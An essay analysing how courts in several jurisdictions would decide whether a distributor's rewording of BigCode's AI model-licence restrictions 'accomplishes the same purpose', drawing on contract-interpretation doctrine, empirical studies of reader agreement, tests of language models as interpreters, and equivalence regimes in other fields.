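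The danger is that judges will invent the purpose. Newington-Bridges (2017) reports in *Wood v Capita Insurance Services [2017] UKSC 24* that Lord Sumption, who sat in both *Arnold* and *Wood*, has mocked judges for speculating about business people's motives, calling it "a luxurious occupation". The risk is especially high with a standard licence because the two sides never discussed what they wanted. Barak can answer that judges who focus on the text also make choices, and that it is better to make them openly.

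Richard Posner, an American judge and economist, treated the question as one of cost. In *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation* (2005), he wrote the total cost of a contract as

C = x + p(x)[y + z + e(x, y, z)]

where x is the cost of negotiating and drafting, p is the probability of a lawsuit, y is the parties' litigation costs, z is the court's costs and e is the cost of a wrong decision. Textual reading keeps y and z low, but it can raise x, because the drafter has to spell out more, and it can raise e if the judge misses something important. Purposive reading usually has the opposite effects.

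A standard licence changes the calculation because the licensor pays x once, while every distributor risks a lawsuit. Suppose adding a statement of purpose to each restriction costs $20,000 and a lawsuit costs everyone involved a total of $200,000. The extra drafting pays for itself if it has a one-in-ten chance of preventing one lawsuit across all distributors. These figures are invented but plausible, and if they are roughly right, BigCode spent too little on x. If nobody ever sues, the drafting saves nothing in court, though distributors would still find it useful.

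### A clause that makes purpose the test

Paragraph 5.1(b) changes the dispute because it makes purpose part of the text. A textualist judge who refused to identify the purpose of the restrictions would be ignoring the words of the contract. Textualists and their opponents should therefore agree that the judge has to ask about purpose, though they will disagree about where to look for it.

A textual judge could not justify, on textual grounds, choosing the narrowest description, which treats each restriction's purpose as its exact scope. That description would let the judge compare the two texts without considering purpose. But it would leave the word "similar" with almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant.

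The textual judge has a better argument from grammar. Paragraph 5.1(b) refers to the purpose of "the restrictions in Attachment A", not the purpose of BigCode or the people who wrote the licence. A judge would still have to determine that purpose, but could reasonably infer it from the restrictions and the rest of the document, without asking what the drafters were thinking.

A purposive lawyer might reply that some terms need outside evidence even in New York. If a contract sets the price of wheat at "the market price", the judge has to hear evidence about the market, and nobody thinks this rewrites the contract. The analogy only partly works, because a market exists independently of the contract, while a restriction's purpose comes at least partly from its wording. It works better for the word "accomplish", because whether a new wording accomplishes anything depends on ordinary facts about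 who the distributor's customers are and what they do with the model. A ban that mentions only "licensed physicians" may be adequate in a product sold only to hospitals but useless in a public app.

The clause does require every judge to inquire into purpose, but a New York judge can meet that requirement and still decide the case from a few pages of text.

### Which evidence of purpose counts?

| Evidence | New York | California | England | France |
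|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble and restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BigCode's published FAQ | If the licence is ambiguous | If the words can bear the meaning it supports | Probably, as background | Yes |
| Earlier public licences | If the licence is ambiguous | If the words can bear the meaning they support | Arguable | Yes |
| The drafters' private notes | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No | Little weight, as the distributor never saw them |

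A court could easily admit the preamble but would find it hard to use, because it gives the licence two aims, preventing misuse and keeping the model open. BigCode wrote that the licence "strives for both the open and responsible Use of the accompanying Model", and explained openness as letting people modify the model and share commercial versions. A distributor could argue that a strict test of equivalence would defeat the aim of openness. But paragraph 5.1(b) refers to the purpose of the restrictions, and openness is the reason for the rest of the licence.

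The wording of the restrictions is better evidence, especially when a judge compares one restriction with another. In the New York land case, neighbouring paragraphs gave rights to the buyer alone, which made it harder to believe that "either party" was a slip. Most of version 1's restrictions depend on someone's purpose or intention, but (f), on unlabelled machine-generated content, and (n), on automated justice, do not. A judge could infer that BigCode made this distinction deliberately. Adding an intent requirement to (f) or (n) would then look like a change of purpose, while removing one from another restriction would only widen it.

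The FAQ's weight is harder to predict. The most helpful precedent for using it is *Investors Compensation Scheme*, where the scheme supplied a plain-English explanatory note with its claim form. Lord Hoffmann began by assuming that someone who read only the note was getting an accurate account of the form. BigCode, however, put its FAQ on a separate web page and defines "License Agreement" as "this document". A Hugging Face employee did link to the FAQ in a discussion thread beside the licence, CarlosMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which helps to show that distributors could easily have found it.

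In *Arnold*, Lord Neuberger suspected that notes from the original drafting would only have shown what one party thought a clause meant, and so would probably have been inadmissible. The FAQ is also one party's opinion, but it was published, so both sides could read it before the distributor accepted the licence. Only the version online at that time matters, because BigCode can edit the page. In New York, a distributor would have to persuade the judge that the licence was ambiguous before relying on the FAQ. That seems achievable, since nothing else in the licence determines how broadly to state the purpose. Unlike the land contract, BigCode's licence also has no clause declaring it to be the parties' complete agreement.

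Licensors have published interpretations of their licences for decades. *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French consultancy inno3, gives two examples. Linus Torvalds attached a note to the Linux kernel explaining that ordinary programs running on it fall outside its licence, and Larry Wall wrote a similar note for scripts in the Perl programming language. No court has ruled on either note, but companies have relied on them for more than thirty years. The consultancy accepts that a judge could disagree with a licensor's reading, but argues that anyone who departs from that reading takes on more of the legal risk.

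Both notes reassured users that they had fewer obligations than they might have feared. A licensor that publishes such an assurance will struggle to sue someone for relying on it. It is much harder to use an FAQ to impose a duty that the licence doesn't clearly contain than to use one as a defence. BigCode's FAQ should therefore protect a distributor who puts the restrictions in product documentation, as BigCode expressly allows. The FAQ would give BigCode weaker support against a distributor who made an edit that it only implicitly discourages.

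Either side could use the drafting history. The preamble to BigScience's August 2022 licence, which the RAIL Initiative published, mentions risks "from racial discrimination to the misuse of sensitive information". That suggests concern about what AI does as well as about malicious users. BigCode dropped that sentence from the preamble in December 2022, before it dropped the ban on discriminatory effects in version 1. In a dispute under version 1, a distributor could therefore argue, quite persuasively, that restriction (l) is no longer aimed at effects. English courts exclude evidence of negotiations, but that objection has less force here because BigCode published these licences to the world and didn't negotiate them with the distributor.

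### Doubt against the drafter

If the meaning is still in real doubt, a court may apply *contra proferentem*, the rule that an unclear term is read against the party that supplied it. The usual justification is that this party could have written the term more clearly. Section 206 of the Restatement contains a version of the rule, and Article 1190 of the French code applies one to standard-form contracts.

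An equivalence dispute involves two drafters. BigCode wrote the licence, so the rule favours the distributor on what the original restrictions forbid and how closely the rewrite must match them. The distributor wrote the new restrictions, so if one of its customers disputes what they cover, a court would read them narrowly in the customer's favour.

Suppose the original and the rewrite each clearly forbid 80 uses and arguably forbid another 20. If a court resolves doubts only against the distributor, the original forbids 100 uses and the rewrite 80, so an accurate paraphrase appears to lose a fifth of the coverage. If it resolves them only against BigCode, the rewrite forbids 20 more uses than the original. If it resolves them against both, each text forbids 80. This last approach is the fairest, but it isn't obvious that a court would take it. BigCode isn't a party to the customer's contract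 and can't claim the customer's protection directly. It would have to argue that the distributor's restrictions bind customers only as far as a court would enforce them against a customer.

California's formulation could help BigCode, because section 1654 of its Civil Code resolves uncertainty against the party who "caused" it. BigCode caused some by leaving "the same purpose" undefined, but the distributor could have avoided the problem by choosing option (a). In *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), a federal appeals court refused to read a copyright licence against the copyright owner who had drafted it, because copyright law assumes that a licence forbids whatever it doesn't authorise. That rule would protect BigCode to the extent that copyright covers the model.

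The rule probably won't decide many cases. Mitchell describes it as a rarely used last resort, and England's Court of Appeal held in *Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup* (2017) that it has a very limited role in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power. A small developer who could not negotiate BigCode's terms would have a stronger argument for applying the rule than a large company with its own lawyers.

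### The hiring tool in two courts

The distributor replaced "intended to or which has the effect of" with "intended to", and the hiring tool ranks women lower without anyone intending it. A textual court would probably be stricter with the distributor here than a purposive court, even though a purposive court can look past clever wording.

A textual judge would start with the original restriction, which covers discriminatory effects as well as intended discrimination. If its purpose were only to stop intended discrimination, the words about effects would be pointless. The judge would not need an FAQ to conclude that preventing those effects is part of the purpose, and that the rewrite fails. It would not help the distributor to show that an effects test is almost impossible to comply with, because after *Arnold* an English judge would answer that people sometimes agree to onerous terms.

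A purposive judge would consider more arguments from both sides. BigCode could point to BigScience's concern about racial discrimination and to its own statements about biased models. The distributor could argue that a licence designed for commercial use can't have been meant to prohibit nearly every ranking of job applicants, and that BigCode itself later removed the effects test. That removal is weak evidence, because it came after the 2022 text and shows only that BigCode wanted different terms for a new model. The distributor would have a real chance, but would probably lose here too, because the rewrite doesn't cover careless discrimination.

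The courts are more likely to disagree about a rewrite that departs further from the original. Suppose the distributor had instead required customers to test any tool that ranks people, and to correct gaps between protected groups that the task doesn't justify. A purposive judge would probably approve, because the new term protects the same people from the same harm and is easier to follow. A textual judge would notice that the original has no exception for justified gaps. The word "similar" might make the rewrite acceptable, but a strict judge could read the exception as permission to discriminate where the task justifies it, which would contradict the original restriction.

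## Do readers agree on whether two wordings mean the same?

Two judges could disagree about whether to approve the rewrite that requires testing, and each could think the answer obvious. Researchers have run experiments on this kind of disagreement, mostly with insurance policies. None of the experiments described here used restrictions from an AI licence, and most asked whether an event fits a contract term, not whether two terms match. The results are still relevant because comparing two restrictions case by case requires asking whether each use fits the original and whether it fits the rewrite.

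### Readers overestimate how many people agree with them

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave 120 people in a queue at a park concession stand one of two short stories about an insurance claim. In one, workers testing sandblasting equipment fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the reader had to decide whether pollution caused the injury. In the other, a ski lodge's blasting damaged a neighbour's house, and the reader had to decide whether "earth movement" caused the damage. Each person also guessed how many of 100 readers would give the same answer. The researchers then put the same stories to 64 state and federal judges at a conference.

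| Story and readers | Said yes | Average guess of those who said yes | Said no | Average guess of those who said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, 60 laypeople | 45% | 61% | 42% | 63% |
| Pollution, 33 judges | 12% | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| Earth movement, 60 laypeople | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| Earth movement, 31 judges | 23% | 71% | 71% | 73% |

The remaining readers couldn't decide. The judges' guesses in the table are about other judges.

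Laypeople split almost evenly on both stories, yet each side thought it had a clear majority. Judges agreed with one another more, and those who thought the damage was not earth movement were nearly right about how many colleagues shared their view. But judges in the minority greatly overestimated their support. The four who thought the contaminated sand was pollution expected, on average, about 70% of judges to agree with them. Most readers, including most judges, were moderately or very confident in their answers. Solan and colleagues concluded that disagreement between readers is better evidence of ambiguity than any one reader's confidence.

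Four judges is a tiny group, and the researchers based both stories on disputes that had already divided courts. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, ran a much larger version with 138 stories and analysed answers from 1,338 people recruited online. In the stories meant to be controversial, people overestimated agreement by 15 percentage points on average. There was some disagreement about the supposedly easy stories too. When Waldon and colleagues thought a claim was obviously covered, 89% of answers agreed with them, but only 72% did when they thought it obviously wasn't. They accept that they probably showed some false consensus bias themselves when they wrote the stories.

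Their policies also elaborated on the disputed terms, which Solan's mostly did not. One defined wind damage as damage from winds of at least 55 miles per hour, but that doesn't settle whether the policy covers a roof hit by wind-driven waves. BigCode's definition of "Harm" probably prevents some arguments in the same way but leaves room for others.

Part of the overestimate is reasonable. Someone who has no idea how opinion divides has one piece of evidence, their own reading. Suppose that only yes and no are possible, and that every split between them is equally likely beforehand. If p is the share of people who give the reader's answer, the share the reader should expect, given that answer, is

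E[p | own answer] = ∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The laypeople's guesses were close to this. It would also explain why Waldon and colleagues found that people sometimes slightly underestimated agreement when nearly everyone agreed. On this account, readers are drawing a sensible conclusion from a sample of one, and the remedy is a bigger sample. A warning may not be enough, since Solan and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people about the bias had no significant effect on it.

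The insurance results probably exaggerate the problem for an equivalence clause in one respect. If a distributor keeps a vague word from the original, readers will disagree about both texts in the same way. For example, if half of readers think the original forbids a particular use, the same half will think the rewrite forbids it, and nobody will see a loss. Now suppose the distributor substitutes another vague word that also divides readers evenly, but how readers interpret the old word doesn't predict how they interpret the new one. A quarter of readers will think the distributor has removed a ban, and another quarter will think the distributor has added one. Replacing one vague word with another is therefore risky even if the two seem equally broad.

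### When the reader has a stake

A distributor usually has a commercial reason to want its wording accepted. Solan and colleagues tested whether readers' judgments depended on who would benefit, and found little difference. When a finding of pollution meant the insurer would pay, 14 of 30 laypeople found pollution, compared with 13 of 30 when it meant the insurer wouldn't. But unlike most distributors, those readers had nothing to gain from the outcome.

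Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed law students about a related problem, ambiguity in statutes. Their abstract, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, distinguishes a judge's own uncertainty about a text from a prediction that ordinary readers would disagree about it. The students' judgments about whether a statute was ambiguous tended to follow their policy preferences. Asking them whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning avoided this bias.

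A distributor would therefore do better to ask "Would our customers read both texts the same way?" than "Do we think they are equivalent?" False consensus bias would still make the distributor more likely to answer yes, so it should also ask some customers.

### Agreeing on text and agreeing on purpose

An equivalence clause requires readers to compare purposes, although people may find it easier to agree on the literal text. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports on studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios, a zero-tolerance alcohol law meant to prevent accidents. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates the law's text but not its purpose, while a driver who has taken ecstasy does the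 reverse.

A law's text and purpose both influenced people's decisions about who had broken it, but the text generally mattered more. The size of this difference varied between countries, because people differed in how much their moral view of an act affected their answer. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral views aside and follow the text. In a separate game, two players who couldn't communicate had an incentive to give matching answers, which made them keep closer to the literal meaning.

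BigCode and a distributor are in a similar position, because they rarely speak and the distributor wants to predict how BigCode would read the new restrictions. It is safer for the distributor to stay close to the original text, even under a clause that permits different wording. The comparison is imperfect because the alcohol law had a known purpose, whereas BigCode gives no separate purpose for each restriction. Paragraph 5.1(b) also makes purpose the test, which might lead readers to give the literal text less weight than the participants did.

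### How licensing lawyers settle doubts

For *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer*, Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30 lawyers and other specialists who work on open-source licences in the United States, and interviewed 16 of them. They asked about experience and opinions but didn't have several lawyers judge the same pair of licences, so the study can't show how often experts agree. The respondents also came from the researchers' contacts, mailing lists and referrals. The team collected 724 email addresses from leading law firms, but no lawyer from those firms completed the survey.

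Several interviewees said that courts have decided too few cases to settle what many terms mean. Lawyers therefore rely on FAQs from the organisations that write licences, on mailing lists, and on what other companies do. One lawyer in private practice said they could advise clients on how to meet community practice, but that the letter of the law was too vague to advise on. Another said that without a court ruling "we're all just kind of guessing".

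The GNU General Public License (GPL) is an example. It requires programs based on GPL code to carry the same licence when someone distributes them. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, says in its FAQ that linking GPL code with other modules makes a combined work that the GPL covers as a whole. Wintersgill and colleagues point out that US copyright law is less clear. One of the lawyers they interviewed thought a company doesn't distribute a GPL program merely by shipping software that calls it at runtime. An interviewee also asked whose intention a court would look for when a developer copies a licence that someone else wrote.

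Some people thought open-source licences were easier to interpret. One lawyer said ambiguities rarely arise in transactions, because American open-source lawyers mostly agree on how the licences work. A compliance specialist without legal training thought many obligations were clear, and that companies in doubt should choose the conservative reading.

These views can be reconciled. Lawyers have had decades to agree on standard licences such as version 2 of the GPL, which dates from 1991. A distributor's new restrictions have no such history, and BigCode's FAQ explains only BigCode's wording. An in-house lawyer told the researchers that even a slight, innocuous-looking change to a standard licence means more vetting, because the result is unfamiliar. A distributor that rewrites restrictions to suit its own contracts may therefore save itself work but create more for its customers' lawyers.

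Software doesn't remove the need for this review. Of the 30 respondents, 21 used compliance tools, mainly to find third-party code. Several trusted the tools to identify code but not to judge whether its use complied with a licence. One lawyer described alarms that turned out to come from a missing word or a misidentified licence.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

A distributor could ask a language model whether the two sets of restrictions mean the same and get an opinion in seconds. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two American law professors, make the best-known case for using models to read contracts in *Generative Interpretation*. According to the summary in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), they argue that models could offer a cheap and consistent guide to how ordinary people understand a text. In their view, models needn't be perfectly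 accurate, as long as they are harder to misuse than alternatives such as dictionaries and a judge's intuition.

Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute about whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that the models had learned from everything from novels to comment threads. In a later case he described them more cautiously, as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

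Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on the 138 insurance stories from Waldon and colleagues. They phrased the question in nine ways that should all lead to the same verdict, such as changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the model agreed that the claim was *not* covered. All nine phrasings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. Three small models gave the same answer to every story when asked the basic yes-or-no question. Asking a Llama model with 70 billion parameters whether it agreed that the claim was "not covered" instead of "covered" changed its share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points.

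OpenAI's GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict on all nine phrasings for only five of the 138 stories, but it gave the same verdict on at least seven phrasings for 125 of them. Agreement across all nine phrasings is a harsh test, because in one phrasing the model is asked whether it disagrees that the claim is not covered, which would confuse many people.

The researchers also compared the models with people. With the most successful phrasing, and after they calibrated its scores using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one case GPT-4 got wrong, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the house. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

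Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a tool that judges might rely on. That standard may be too strict if the alternative is one person's intuition. Even on the stories that Waldon and colleagues thought were easy, people gave the expected answer only 89% or 72% of the time, so GPT-4 may have been about as good a guide to majority opinion as a randomly chosen reader. Martínez (2025) was more positive in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that GPT-4 matched the lay majority on 78% of questions from decided American cases, and concluded that models can track public consensus at least as well as courts do.

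To test whether a model treats equivalent wordings alike, someone first has to decide which wordings are equivalent, and the equivalence clause creates the same problem. Jonathan Choi used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's work, and found that models' answers varied considerably. Purushothama and colleagues object that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a model that gave a different answer might have been correctly answering a different question.

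Newer models are more stable. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues that tested OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly consistent across phrasings, but its answers still didn't track people's well. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked commercial models with a reasoning step which side should win a legal case, and got inconsistent answers even when they repeated exactly the same prompt. But predicting the winner of a whole case is harder than interpreting one term, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these.

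Even a more capable model can't represent readers with a single verdict if they split evenly on a restriction. To be useful, it would have to predict the split. In 2023, Waldon and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 did this poorly without examples of human answers, predicting too much agreement, much as people do. It did better when given examples but was still far from reliable.

A distributor can also mislead itself by rephrasing the question until a model's answer favors the rewrite, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". It would be safer to write the questions and test cases before looking at any answers, and then to ask about each text separately so that the prompt doesn't reveal which verdict would be convenient.

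### Checking a rewrite before using it

A distributor's sincere belief that its rewrite is equivalent is weak evidence that other people will agree. Asking even a few people independently would help. If 40% of readers would see an important difference between the two texts, the chance that five randomly chosen readers would all miss it is only about 8% (0.6⁵). Colleagues who helped draft the rewrite are a much worse sample because they know what it is supposed to mean.

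A larger distributor could run a survey. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues propose in *Interpreting a contract* that courts survey people similar to those whom a consumer contract binds, and adopt the meaning that a clear majority chooses. If no meaning has a clear majority, the court would treat the term as ambiguous. For an equivalence clause, a distributor could show the original restrictions to 200 people and the rewrite to another 200, and ask both groups which of several uses are forbidden, so nobody would have to judge equivalence directly. If 80% thought the original forbade automated asylum decisions and only 45% thought the rewrite did, the rewrite would have a serious gap.

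With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between them is up to about 10 percentage points, so the survey could miss a small loss. Waldon and colleagues paid each participant $0.85 to read three stories. At that rate, surveying 400 people would cost $340 before fees.

Readers can agree completely on which uses each text forbids and still disagree about its purpose, as they might over restriction (l) and the hiring tool. Surveying more people about what the words forbid won't settle that disagreement.

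## Who decides when the licence names nobody?

The distributor has to choose a wording before it can sell anything, even when readers disagree about a restriction's purpose. Nobody has the final decision under BigCode's licence, so several people may judge the same rewrite at different times. For most rewrites, the distributor is probably the only one who ever does.

### From the distributor to the court

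Suppose a company fine-tunes StarCoder, rewrites BigCode's restrictions to fit its terms of service and launches a coding assistant. Its lawyer, or an engineer if it has no lawyer, decides that the new wording accomplishes the same purpose. The company does not have to tell BigCode, wait for a reply or record its reasons. If nobody complains, this is the only decision anyone makes about the rewrite.

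The company could ask the licensor first. BigCode's FAQ offers to answer questions about the licence, but BigCode has no procedure for approving a new wording. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes this family of licences, describes a procedure for a related problem. If a user has fixed a model's limitation and wants to use the model for something the licence forbids, it advises them to contact the model's author, who can grant a separate licence for that use. A licensor could approve a rewrite in the same way, and would then struggle to sue over it.

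The person to ask is the licensor, who isn't always BigCode, because BigCode lets anyone use the text of its licence for their own models. If a university releases a model under that text, the university is the licensor, and BigCode's opinion of a rewrite has no special authority. Two licensors with identical licences could give opposite answers about the same rewrite. RAIL Initiative's FAQ lists BigCode as the body that "governs" the 2022 text, but this seems to mean that BigCode decides on changes to the text, since the FAQ's advice on enforcement gives the governing body no role.

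The licensor may not see the rewritten restriction until months later, if ever. It can read the terms of a public product, but not a supplier's private contract with a bank. The bank could compare the rewrite with the original, but customers rarely object to restrictions that are too loose.

A distributor shouldn't treat the licensor's silence as approval. The licence sets no deadline for objecting, and the usual time limit for suing over a written contract is four years in California and six in New York and England. If the licensor read the rewrite and acted as though it was acceptable, the distributor could argue that the licensor had given up the right to object. That argument is weak if the licensor never saw the wording.

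RAIL Initiative advises a licensor who finds a breach to contact the licensee first, because the breach may be a mistake, and then the platform that hosts the model. It advises treating court as the exception. Many disputes would presumably end at the first step, with the two sides agreeing on a third wording. Other distributors would learn nothing from the agreement unless someone published it.

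Outsiders can also report a model to the platform. The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a modified model released without any of the original restrictions, which staff could check in a minute. A reworded list of restrictions is much harder to check, because staff would have to judge its purpose with no more guidance than the distributor had, and they may have thousands of other complaints to deal with.

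American copyright law lets platforms avoid deciding whether the restrictions are equivalent. To be protected from liability under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform must remove material after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. If the distributor formally disputes the complaint, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. But this procedure only works if copyright covers the model, and it doesn't apply to a product that the distributor runs on its own servers.

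A court makes the final decision, but only if someone with the right to sue does so. As an invented example, suppose 200 distributors rewrite their restrictions and 40 get it wrong. If licensors read one rewrite in ten and object to half of the faulty ones they see, they will object to two. The other 38 distributors will keep using their faulty wording. Licensors would have to read far more contracts than this before their opinion mattered as much as the distributors'.

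### Who has to prove it?

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In American and English civil cases, the person making a claim normally has to show that it is more likely true than not. A licensor suing a distributor for breach of contract would therefore have to prove that the rewrite doesn't accomplish the same purpose as the original restriction.

A copyright claim in New York would probably work the same way. *Bourne v. Walt Disney* (1995) concerned whether Disney's licences let it use songs from *Snow White* and *Pinocchio* on home videos. The federal appeals court held that when both sides agree a licence exists but disagree about its scope, the copyright owner must prove that the use fell outside it. A model licensor could reply that paragraph 5.1 permits sharing only on certain conditions, and that a distributor who relies on the permission should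 have to show that it met them.

French law is more favourable to the licensor. Under Article 1353 of the Civil Code, a person who demands performance of an obligation must prove that it exists, and a person who claims to have discharged it must prove that they did. BigCode might only have to point to paragraph 5.1, and the distributor would then have to show that its wording complies.

A distributor that wants certainty could sue first and ask a court to declare the rewrite acceptable. In *Medtronic v. Mirowski Family Ventures* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a patent owner still had to prove infringement even though its licensee had started the case. By the same reasoning, a distributor that asks a court whether it has infringed a model licensor's rights shouldn't take on the burden of proof just by suing first.

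The burden of proof matters for questions of fact but not for questions of law, such as the meaning of an unambiguous restriction, because a judge has to choose an answer to those. One question of fact is whether any of the distributor's customers are likely to do what the rewrite no longer forbids, and the distributor has most of the evidence on that. A dated comparison of the original and rewritten restrictions would help the distributor show that it took care, but it might also show the licensor which lost restrictions the distributor had noticed and accepted.

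### Can the licensor switch off a downloaded model?

Paragraph 7 of the licence reserves the licensor's right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation" of the agreement, apparently without waiting for a court. This right is almost useless against a downloaded copy because, as BigCode admits in its FAQ, the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting it. Remote restriction is possible if the model is behind an API, a connection through which other software sends it requests, because the host can revoke a user's access key. If a distributor hosts the model, the distributor rather than BigCode controls the keys.

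Paragraph 7 is also worded narrowly. It mentions "the Model", and BigCode defines "Modifications of the Model" separately, so a fine-tuned version may fall outside it. It covers only usage that violates the licence, and a distributor with a faulty rewrite may have broken only the rules on sharing. It also doesn't make the licensor the judge of what counts as a violation, so it wouldn't justify cutting off a distributor over a rewrite that a court later accepted.

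BigScience's earlier licence came slightly closer to remote control. It required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, though the licensor still depended on them to install it. According to the RAIL Initiative, the drafters were thinking of critical failures that a new version would fix. Some developers feared having to pay for every update, even if the new model was worse, and BigCode left the requirement out of version 1 of its licence.

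### What changes if the contract names a decider

If paragraph 5.1(b) accepted only restrictions that the licensor considered equivalent "in its sole discretion", a court would ask whether the licensor had made its decision properly. The court might uphold a refusal even if the judge would have approved the rewrite.

American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, as section 205 of the Restatement records. The New York Court of Appeals applied it to a test provider's discretion in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995). A student's second SAT score was 410 points higher than his first, and the company suspected that someone else had sat the test for him. Its standard contract let it cancel questionable scores but invited him to send further information. He sent evidence that he had been ill the first time and that people had seen him in the room the second time. The company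 relied on handwriting experts and didn't seriously consider his evidence. The court ordered it to do so in good faith, but did not order it to release the score.

A distributor in New York could use *Dalton* to insist that the licensor read its explanation, especially if the licence invited one, but not to insist on approval.

Clear wording can remove even that protection. In *Moran v. Erk* (2008), a contract for the sale of a house depended on approval by each side's lawyer, and the same New York court refused to imply a requirement that a lawyer act in good faith when withholding approval. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the express right not to market Tom Waits's recordings. A California appeals court also refused to use good faith to limit a right that the contract gave plainly, as long as the other side still got something in return. Under a model licence,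 the distributor gets a free model and can always choose option (a), so an American court might well decline to limit the licensor's discretion.

The main English authority is *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). A ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in his employer's opinion, he had caused his own death. BP concluded that he had killed himself, but the UK Supreme Court held, by three to two, that BP had not reached that opinion properly. A party with the power to make such a decision under a contract must consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and avoid a conclusion that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. Calling the discretion absolute doesn't normally remove these limits. In *Mallone v BPB Industries* (2002), directors had "absolute discretion" over how many share options a dismissed executive could keep, but the Court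 of Appeal found it irrational for them to leave him with none.

Under the *Braganza* duty, a licensor that takes a narrow view of the restriction's purpose could reject a rewrite on that basis, because the view is reasonable even if others disagree. It would probably breach the duty if it rejected the rewrite because the distributor was a competitor, or if it approved one company's wording and refused the same wording from another for no reason.

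An independent expert has no such conflict of interest, and courts interfere even less. In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), the rent for a hotel depended on its "average room rate", and the parties disagreed about whether this meant advertised prices or the prices guests paid. The English High Court held that the expert's choice between the two was binding even if it was wrong, because the expert had answered the question the parties had agreed to refer. An answer to a different question would have been invalid. So an expert asked about "the same purpose" could describe the purpose badly and still bind the parties, but could not decide instead whether the new restrictions were good policy. Later English judges have been more reluctant to assume that parties wanted an expert to have the last word on legal questions.

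An arbitrator works more like a private judge, hearing both sides and applying the law. American courts will set aside an award if there was corruption or serious unfairness, or if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court asked only whether the arbitrator had at least arguably interpreted the contract. English law allows appeals on points of law in some cases, though the parties can exclude them.

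Either arrangement could settle one dispute fairly quickly. But the decision would normally bind only the licensor and that distributor, and if it stayed private, the next distributor would learn nothing from it about what "the same purpose" means.

A licence steward, the organisation that maintains a licence's text, can give one answer for everybody, but it may not be a party to any of the contracts. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that maintains a widely used set of copyright licences, says it is not a party to them unless it is licensing its own material. A distributor that thought a steward had treated it unfairly might therefore have no contract with the steward on which to base a good-faith or *Braganza* claim. The distributor's main protection would be the steward's published procedure.

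### Equivalence tests in other fields

Officials and companies in other fields regularly decide whether a substitute is close enough to the original. The four systems below each deal with a version of BigCode's problem.

| System | Test | Who decides | Approval before or after use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, option (b) | Same purpose | No named decider | No approval; any objection comes after | Copy of the original licence |
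| Creative Commons ShareAlike 3.0 | Same purpose, meaning and effect | Creative Commons | Before | Public list of approved licences |
| Building codes | Meets the code's intent and is at least as good on listed qualities | Local building official | Before | Permit file, with written reasons for a refusal |
| US federal procurement | "Substantially the same as" the standard clause; for subcontracts, its "substance" | Government contracting officer; the contractor first for subcontracts | Before for the main contract, usually after for subcontracts | Published regulation and marked changes |
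| EU data protection | Same obligations in substance | The company that hires the subcontractor first, then its client or a regulator | Before for the choice of subcontractor, usually after for the wording | Written contract and list of companies in the chain |

The other four all add something easier to check than purpose, such as effect, listed qualities or the substance of an obligation. In each, an identifiable person or body has the authority to reject a substitute and can see or obtain the text.

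### Approval in advance

A ShareAlike licence lets people adapt a photograph or an article if they release the adaptation on the same terms. Version 3.0 also let them release it under other licences that Creative Commons had approved. Creative Commons' *Unported/3.0/BY-SA* requires an approved licence to have terms with the same purpose, meaning and effect as the original's "License Elements", which are attribution and ShareAlike. The approved licence must also let people put adaptations back under the Creative Commons licence.

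BigCode's clause would have been much stricter if it had used the words "meaning and effect". A ban on intended discrimination may share a general purpose with a ban on discriminatory effects, but the two clearly differ in effect.

But nobody found out how well this test works. Creative Commons (2013) acknowledged on its mailing list that it had never named a licence compatible with version 3.0, so the definition "was never put into practice". The phrase was still in a draft of version 4.0 that *Compatibility* (interi, 2012) quotes, but Creative Commons eventually moved it from the licence to a separate procedure.

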